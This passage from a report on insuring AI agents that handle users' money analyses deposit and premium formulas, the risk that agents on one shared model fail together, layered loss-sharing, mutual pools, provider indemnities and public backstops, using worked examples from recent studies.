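Hua and colleagues proposed the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026 to set settlement rules for jobs in which an agent handles the user's money. The fee goes into escrow. An underwriter assesses the job and quotes a premium for the user and a deposit for the agent's provider. If both accept, the agent receives the user's money. If the agent then causes a covered loss, the loss comes out of the deposit first, and the underwriter pays the rest. If the provider refuses to post a deposit, the user can still go ahead without cover.

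The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use a simple schedule. With M for the money at risk and p̂ for the underwriter's estimate of the failure chance, the deposit is:

D = M / (1 + e^(−k(p̂ − m)))

The deposit is half of M when p̂ = m, and k sets how sharply it rises around that point. The premium is p̂ × (M − D), the expected loss that the deposit doesn't cover, plus a percentage loading.

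This calculation uses m = 0.2 and k = 10, the settings that reduced users' losses most in one of the paper's experiments, and treats a year of each example agent's work as one job. With p̂ at 1% and M at $100,000, the provider posts about $13,000 and the user pays $870 before any loading. These amounts are the same whether the agent's model has one user or a thousand, because p̂ describes one job at a time. In the single-model pool's shock year, the failed agents' deposits would pay about $5.3 million, and the underwriter would owe $35.1 million after collecting $870,000 in premiums.

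The simulation could not show this because its 5,000 jobs fail independently. Each job has its own randomly drawn size and chance of failure, and the chance of failure averages 15%. With an accurate underwriter and no loading on the premium, 44.6% of users bought cover and average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. Hua and colleagues correctly conclude that premiums need a loading, but the deficit is weak evidence for this because an underwriter that charges only the expected loss has a roughly even chance of losing money. A 10% loading turned the deficit into a surplus of $3,419. When they doubled the premium, only 12.6% of users bought cover and average losses fell by only 24%.

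The result was more worrying when the underwriter failed to recognise any of the risky jobs. Premiums became very low, 82% of users bought cover, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Users' losses still fell by up to 91%, the best result in the study, because the simulation counts every covered user as fully paid even when the underwriter has no money left. Anyone who looked only at the figures for users would therefore choose the design that is certain to default.

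A loading can build up a reserve, but slowly. If the underwriter added 60% to the $870 premium in the single-model pool, it would gain about $870,000 in each year without a shock, after paying ordinary claims. It would need about 40 such years to cover one shock, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the defect would occur before then.

The settlement rules would work with a better pricing formula. An underwriter could add the cost of capital for shared failures, divided among agents according to each one's part in the pool's worst years, without changing the escrow and claims process. Hua and colleagues describe their pricing model as deliberately minimal and name stress conditions and tail risk as subjects for further research.

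### Insured Agents

In *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026; first released in December 2025), an insurer posts the main stake so that the agent does not have to. The insurer, which may itself be an agent, charges a premium and gets access to the agent's private logs. If a user proves a loss, the payment comes out of the insurer's stake. The agent may also post a smaller deductible.

The stakes come in layers. One specialist insurer might test the agent's resistance to manipulation, and another might check its spending limits. A master insurer then posts the final bond, treating the agent as less risky because it has both certificates.

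Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium if three conditions hold. The user must gain more from pursuing a valid claim than the process costs. The agent's deductible and future business must together be worth more than the agent could gain by cheating. The insurer's stake must be at least as large as the loss.

That last condition covers a single transaction between one agent and one user. Suppose ten insurers each cover 100 of the agents in the single-model pool, and each posts $500,000. Each insurer can pay five $100,000 losses and averages fewer than one claim in an ordinary year. In the shock year, each has about 40 failures and owes about $4 million. Competition among the insurers has not spread the risk, because all ten are exposed to the same shock. If a master insurer backs them, it owes the $35.4 million that their collateral doesn't cover.

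The certificates offer little protection against such an event. If the specialists run the same tests on every agent, tests that miss a defect in one agent will miss it in all of them, and the master insurer will have reduced its bond for each. The other conditions also weaken, because an operator whose clients are leaving has less future business to protect, and an insurer that has already lost its stake has less to lose by denying a valid claim.

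Hu and Chen list modeling correlated failures from shared base models as an open problem. Until such failures can be modeled, a user should treat proof of cover as evidence only that the insurer can pay for an isolated failure, and should ask how many other agents the same stake supports.

### A portfolio with system-wide events

Xu and colleagues came closer to testing joint failure. They built a synthetic portfolio to compare a premium formula in the style of the Agentic Risk Standard with one that adds a charge for tail losses. Their appendix lists five runs with different random draws, 5,000 jobs per run, ten actions per job, and system-wide events at rates of 0, 1% and 5%. The tail charge is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, multiplied by a factor that ranges from 0 to 1.

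Solvency here means that one period's premiums cover that period's claims and administrative costs, with no outside capital or reinsurance.

| Multiple of the tail loss | Solvent, Agentic Risk Standard style | Solvent, with tail charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |

Even the better formula fails in one period out of five at the highest charge. At a multiple of 0.3, no combination of the other settings that Xu and colleagues tried raised the solvency rate above about 43%. The charge also deters buyers. At that multiple, 14.8% of potential customers bought the tail-loaded cover, compared with 31.1% for the cheaper formula. Because the definition of solvency counts only premiums, the comparison may be unfair to a design in which deposits pay part of each loss.

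Xu and colleagues don't break these figures down by the rate of system-wide events, but they report that such events mattered much less than underpricing in the range they tested. This finding gives little reassurance about pools because it follows largely from the measure, the share of solvent periods. An event with a 1% chance per period can lower that share by at most one percentage point, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion. When a formula already fails in more than 95% of periods, a change that small would go unnoticed.

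This measure can be very misleading. With a fund sized for independent failures, the single-model pool is solvent in about 99% of years but short by about $38 million in the remaining 1%.

Their proof is more useful here than their simulation. They prove that if a large pool's assets per member are less than the average loss in a shock year, its chance of ruin is at least the chance of the shock. Pricing individual jobs more accurately doesn't change this, so they call for limits, reinsurance or a public backstop for the shared part of the risk.

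### An audit checklist

A reviewer can apply the following checks to a published design or to a pool that is already running:

1. Add up everything that the stake promises to cover, including promises to other pools, and divide by the stake. A ratio above 1 means that some claimants are relying on the same money.
2. Take one agent and change only the popularity of its model. If the required stake doesn't change, the scheme doesn't charge for joint failure.
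3. Make 40% of the agents on the most common model fail on the same day, and compare the claims with the money available. Repeat this for the most common cloud and software package.
4. Revalue the stakes at the prices likely on that day.
5. Compare the dates on which claims fall due with the dates on which the pool can use the money. Ethereum, for example, doesn't calculate its correlation penalty until about 18 days after the offence.
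6. Ask how much the pool is short when it fails, as well as how often it fails.
7. Repeat the checks after a major model release. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a release should trigger a new assessment of the cover.

Rapid growth can be a warning sign. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, cover was most popular when the underwriter had missed all the risk, so the operators of a pool that charges much less than its rivals should be able to explain why. Other warning signs are a fund not much larger than a year's expected claims, surpluses that go straight back to investors, and a coverage ratio that the operators quote in the pool's own token.

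A record without claims is weak evidence that a pool is safe from joint failure. If a pool of 1,000 agents has no claims for five years, that is good evidence that ordinary failures are rare, with an annual chance below about 0.06% per agent. (It could also mean that users don't know how to claim.) But a shock that hits many agents at once has had only five years in which to appear, however many agents the pool has. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the pool has a defect that causes a joint failure once a century on average. After ten years without such a failure, that probability has fallen only to 47.5%, and after 50 years it is still 38%.

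## Who pays for the losses a pool cannot absorb

The single-model pool of 1,000 agents would have to lock up about $40,400 per agent to cover its shock year in full. Many operators will refuse to tie up that much money, and someone else has to bear the losses their stakes don't cover. Insurers that cover AI agents mostly avoid losses that start with a model provider, which leaves the surviving members, the provider, the government, and the people the agents harmed.

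### Dividing a $40 million loss

Insurers divide a large loss into layers, and each layer pays only after the one below it has run out. The table shows one way to divide the $40.4 million that the pool owes when a defect makes 404 agents fail.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.0 million | Operators of the failed agents, from a $5,000 bond each |
| Next | $10.0 million | The pool's shared fund |
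| Next | $3.0 million | Surviving members, through a call of $5,000 each |
| Next | $15.0 million | A reinsurer or other outside investor |
| Last | $10.4 million | The model provider, or a public scheme if the defect hit many pools |

Under this plan, the members lock up $15 million, including $5 million of bonds. At 10% a year, that costs $1,500 per agent, compared with $4,040 for covering the whole loss. But if nobody covers the last two layers, claimants receive 37 cents on the dollar, or 30 cents if the call also raises nothing.

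A reinsurer, which insures other insurers and pools, could hold the $15 million layer more cheaply than the members. The layer pays out once a century, so its expected cost is $150 per agent per year, while locking up the $15 million would cost each member $1,500 a year. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and factory fires can use the same capital for all of them, because they seldom happen in the same year. It loses this advantage if it backs many pools that rely on the same model, because a failure of that model would make it owe all of them at once, or $1.5 billion for a hundred pools.

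### What insurers cover now

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers limit their exposure to joint losses from agents by excluding some events, such as large outages at model providers, and by capping coverage in the tens of millions of dollars. The highest limit they found on a policy written for AI is $50 million. One such policy could cover the pool's entire shock loss, but it would pay nothing if it excluded failures of upstream providers. The exclusion can also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the operator's setup caused an agent's wrong payment.

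Some policies do not cover outside models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an add-on to AXA XL's cyber policy that covers companies developing or deploying their own generative models but not users of services such as ChatGPT. Most agents in the example run on someone else's model.

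General business policies are also changing. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By CSIS's count, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. But *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that brokers are urging businesses to check whether their policies still cover AI.

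The wording of the exclusions matters more to a pool than the number of filings. The standard exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they would not affect most claims for misdirected payments. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to professional liability policies and bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include nearly everything an agent does. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

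Other insurers are adding cover. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Coalition followed in December with additions to its cyber policy that expand and confirm its cover for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). An operator buying such a policy should ask whether it pays when the model provider is at fault.

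### A gap in 26 products

Leung and colleagues systematically looked for insurance against joint losses. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public documents whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear, or did not address it. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious answer if doubt remained.

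The 26 items addressed 461 combinations and expressly covered 52.7% of them. None covered aggregation, the combined losses when one provider's failure hits many policyholders. Three left it unclear whether they would pay a single policyholder's claim after such a failure, but paying one claim would not help an insurer that owed a thousand others.

The method counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it, even when the contract might not pay. That makes 52.7% an upper limit, but it strengthens the finding on aggregation, since even this generous count found no cover for it. The choice of items is a bigger weakness, because all 26 concern policies for businesses, while cover for an insurer's combined losses normally comes from private reinsurance contracts. The finding also describes the market in May 2026, before the Cowbell and Coalition announcements.

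They then compare six structures that could fill the gap, in the order in which they expect them to appear:

| Structure | Constraint it relaxes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity from the model provider | Uncertainty about some legal costs, but not correlation | Providers refuse open-ended liability |
| Operators using several providers, with contractual promises to do so | Lack of independence | The backup must really work |
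| Mutual pool, or an insurer owned by the company it insures | Affordability, because members keep small losses and buy cover for large ones | Members need similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Lack of independence and affordability, across many insurers | Hard to define who belongs |
| Catastrophe bond | Shortage of capital for extreme losses, which investors take on | No accepted measure to trigger payment |
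| Government backstop | Affordability of losses too large for private capital | Little political pressure before a disaster |

A mutual pool may be further off than its third place suggests. It relies on buying cover for its largest losses, and Leung and colleagues could not find such cover. An insurer owned by a single company has a similar problem, because it sets aside only the company's own money. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this option, which would not help the operators who use their models.

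### Calls on members after the event

Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs since 1855. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) explains how the twelve main clubs divide a large claim. The shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million, and the clubs share the next $90 million. Reinsurance covers the claim up to $2.35 billion, and overspill cover adds another $1 billion. If all of that runs out, the clubs can charge their members.

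This system's largest claim arose in March 2024, when the container ship Dali struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The clubs now expect to pay more than $2.8 billion. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the claim is the first to reach the overspill layer, where about $300 million of cover remains. One reinsurer initially refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs, which hold $6.8 billion in reserves, advanced the money until it agreed. They have not yet had to charge members for the claim.

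The US nuclear industry relies on calls much sooner. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any one reactor costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors pay a share, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available at more than $16 billion.

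That money would arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the maximum call as $24.7 million per reactor per year, so 95 reactors would provide about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full amount would take about seven years. The annual cap protects owners from a sudden bill but may keep victims waiting. Nobody knows how well the calls would work, because no accident has cost more than the private insurance covers. Even the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million.

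A call works when one member is hit because the others carry on earning. After the Dali collision, other ships still carried cargo, and an accident at one reactor would normally leave the other 94 selling electricity. In the single-model pool, by contrast, every surviving agent runs on the faulty model. The amount each paying member owes is:

Call = shortfall / (survivors × share able to pay)

After the bonds and the shared fund are spent, the 596 survivors must cover a shortfall of $28.4 million. If all of them can pay, each owes about $47,600. If only half can pay, each owes about $95,000, nearly as much as the largest loss an agent in this pool can cause. Some may then refuse or go out of business, which would increase what the rest owe. Capping each survivor's payments at $5,000 a year would make them easier to bear, but the pool would need more than nine years to raise the money even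 if everyone paid.

A pool can make a small call safer by taking the money from the survivors' bonds, which it already holds. The $5,000 call in the table would use up those bonds, so operators would have to replace them before their agents could resume work.

Members may also try to leave before the pool charges them for its losses. Shipowners' clubs handle this with a release call, a payment that ends a departing member's liability for later calls. West P&I, one of the clubs, set its release call at 15% of premium for the 2026/27 policy year. At that rate, an operator with a $1,000 premium could pay the agent pool $150 to leave and avoid a call of $47,600. The pool would need the right to raise the release call as soon as a shock occurred, or to hold departing members liable for events that happened while they were members.

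*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual pools for AI, modeled on those shipowners use, with one each for finance, healthcare and human resources. Membership would be compulsory for large users, so that careful companies could not stay out and leave the pools with the riskiest members. Each pool would pay its own claims up to $50 million. All the pools would share losses between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurance would cover anything larger.

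Sharing losses among sectors helps only if the sectors fail separately. Suppose three pools share the middle layer equally, and one of them has a $200 million loss. It pays the first $50 million and a third of the remaining $150 million, so its bill falls to $100 million. If a defect in a common model costs all three pools $200 million each, each pays the first $50 million of its own loss and a third of the combined remaining $450 million. That is $200 million each, the same as without sharing. Afroze does not address this case. Grouping members by model provider and sharing losses between the groups would match the risk better.

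Trout and colleagues suggest another kind of mutual, in which the leading AI developers insure each other against catastrophes, as nuclear plant owners do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. This avoids part of the problem, since a defect in one developer's model leaves its rivals' models working. But with so few members, each would carry a large share of any loss. A disaster that made customers or investors distrust AI in general would also hurt them all at once.

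### Making the model provider pay

The provider can test a model before release and withdraw a faulty update for everyone, while an operator usually can't inspect the model. Making the provider pay for defects would therefore put the cost on the party best placed to prevent them.

Current contracts put almost none of the loss on the model provider. If each operator pays $3,000 a year in model fees, the usual liability cap of twelve months' fees limits recovery for the 404 failed agents to $1.2 million, or 3% of the loss. A test that prevented the defect would save the pool $40.4 million but the provider only $1.2 million in compensation, although it would also protect the provider's reputation. CSIS notes that the main providers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. These indemnities do not cover fraud or harm from an agent's own actions.

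In the example, accepting full liability for the shock would cost the provider an average of about $400 per agent per year, because the defect gives each agent a 0.4% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The provider would probably raise its prices to cover this. Operators already bear the same expected cost through the pool, so they would be no worse off, and the provider would have a strong reason to reduce that cost.

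Whether a provider could pay is less certain. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, enough to cover the shock losses of about seven such pools. Providers can also use their own money. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its balance sheet, an amount that would cover 37 pools. But a widely used model could serve many more pools than that, and its provider would face their claims just as customers were leaving.

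Full liability could also make operators careless about how much money an agent can move and which payments a person must approve. Operators should therefore still pay the first part of each loss through the $5,000 bond.

Nuclear law is stricter. Trout and colleagues describe rules that make one party liable without proof of negligence and protect its suppliers from lawsuits. This simplifies claims and lets insurers concentrate on the technology rather than on what a court might decide. Applying these rules to agents would be harder because the provider and the operator both influence the result.

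A limited indemnity may be easier to negotiate. To cover the last $10.4 million in the table, the provider would have to pay about $25,700 per failed agent. That is more than eight times the assumed annual fees, but the expected cost is only about $104 per agent per year. The contract would have to define a defect carefully. If payment depended on the provider withdrawing the model, for example, the provider would have a reason to leave a bad version running. It would be safer to have an independent investigator with access to both sides' logs decide whether there was a defect.

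### A public backstop

Governments have covered losses that private insurers refused, notably from terrorism. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI but not put it into effect until better loss data exist. Companies and their insurers would pay first, then an industry fund financed by charging its members after the event, and finally the federal government. The law would specify in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event.

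Vague wording about which events are covered can delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion of cover, partly over whether the attack was an act of war, and settled only in 2024. Certifying an AI event could be harder than certifying a nuclear accident, because reactors are at known sites, while a faulty model may be in use at thousands of companies with no common regulator.

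CSIS roughly estimates the private layer at $500 million and the industry fund at the low tens of billions. The example pool's loss alone is far too small to reach either threshold. If the same defect hit 13 such pools, their combined losses would pass $500 million and the industry fund would start to pay. With a $20 billion fund, federal money would be needed only if the defect hit more than 500 pools. A designer therefore can't count on a public scheme to pay the pool's last $10.4 million after an ordinary vendor defect.

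The Price-Anderson backstop also does not guarantee payment above the liability limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would have to approve any such payment, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. An AI scheme modelled closely on the act would give victims a procedure for seeking more money but no guarantee of receiving it.

A stronger guarantee could make the pool less careful. Suppose the government covered all losses above the pool's first $15 million and charged nothing for it. The pool would need the same $15 million whether a defect could reach 20% of its agents or 80%, so it would have no financial reason to charge more for a model that many of its agents use. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance scheme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged this kind of carelessness.

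Charging for the guarantee would help. In the single-model pool, the expected cost of losses above $15 million is about $254 per agent per year. If the charge rose with the number of agents a likely defect would affect, operators would again save money by choosing a model that fewer agents use. Requiring members to pay part of every loss, however large, would have a similar effect.

A free guarantee can encourage members to crowd onto one model long before any loss occurs. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, but this seems wrong when the guarantee is free. Trout and colleagues make a better case for a public role. Governments can't credibly promise to stand aside in a disaster, so they already provide an unwritten guarantee for free. A written scheme would let them charge for the guarantee and require safety measures in return.

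### Could private insurers do it by 2030?

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the private market. They think that if the industry builds shared infrastructure, a large company could buy billions of dollars of cover for its AI agents from several insurers by 2030. The parts of that infrastructure most relevant to a pool are a common incident database and catastrophe models, which simulate how much one event could cost many policyholders. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear an event costing in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty, and they reserve government support for much larger disasters.

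Better data could greatly reduce the capital an insurer needs to cover the example pool, though it would not make a defect less harmful. An insurer that can't rule out a defect reaching every agent must be ready for $100 million in claims, of which it would pay $85 million after the bonds and the shared fund are used. If shared data showed that no defect would reach more than half the agents, the insurer's share would fall to about $38 million.

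Insurers' products don't currently match the incidents on record very well. Leung and colleagues cite their companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance, which caused none of those incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type. With a shared database, insurers could correct mismatches like this fairly quickly. The database would provide less information about rare joint failures, since thousands of incidents may include very few of them.

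The timetable is ambitious. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a major line of business, and insurers never built a good system for checking their customers' security. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can test agents directly instead of waiting for years of claims. They point out that nuclear insurers rated risks accurately by the 1970s despite having little data, which they attribute partly to on-site inspections and dedicated engineering staff. This precedent is weaker for AI agents because the inspections covered separate plants, while thousands of agents may fail together. The lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents and would benefit from the predicted growth.

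The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, share the optimism and expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as it did for cyber risk. The policies from Cowbell and Coalition support that view for isolated failures. Joint failures are still a problem even for opponents of broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told analysts in October 2026 that there had been very few claims and that the industry still needed to understand how AI risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

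A pool like the one in the example needs an insurer willing to drop the exclusion for upstream providers, because a policy with that exclusion would pay nothing after the defect, whatever its limit. Higher limits would change little, since policies with limits of $50 million already exist and the shock costs $40.4 million.
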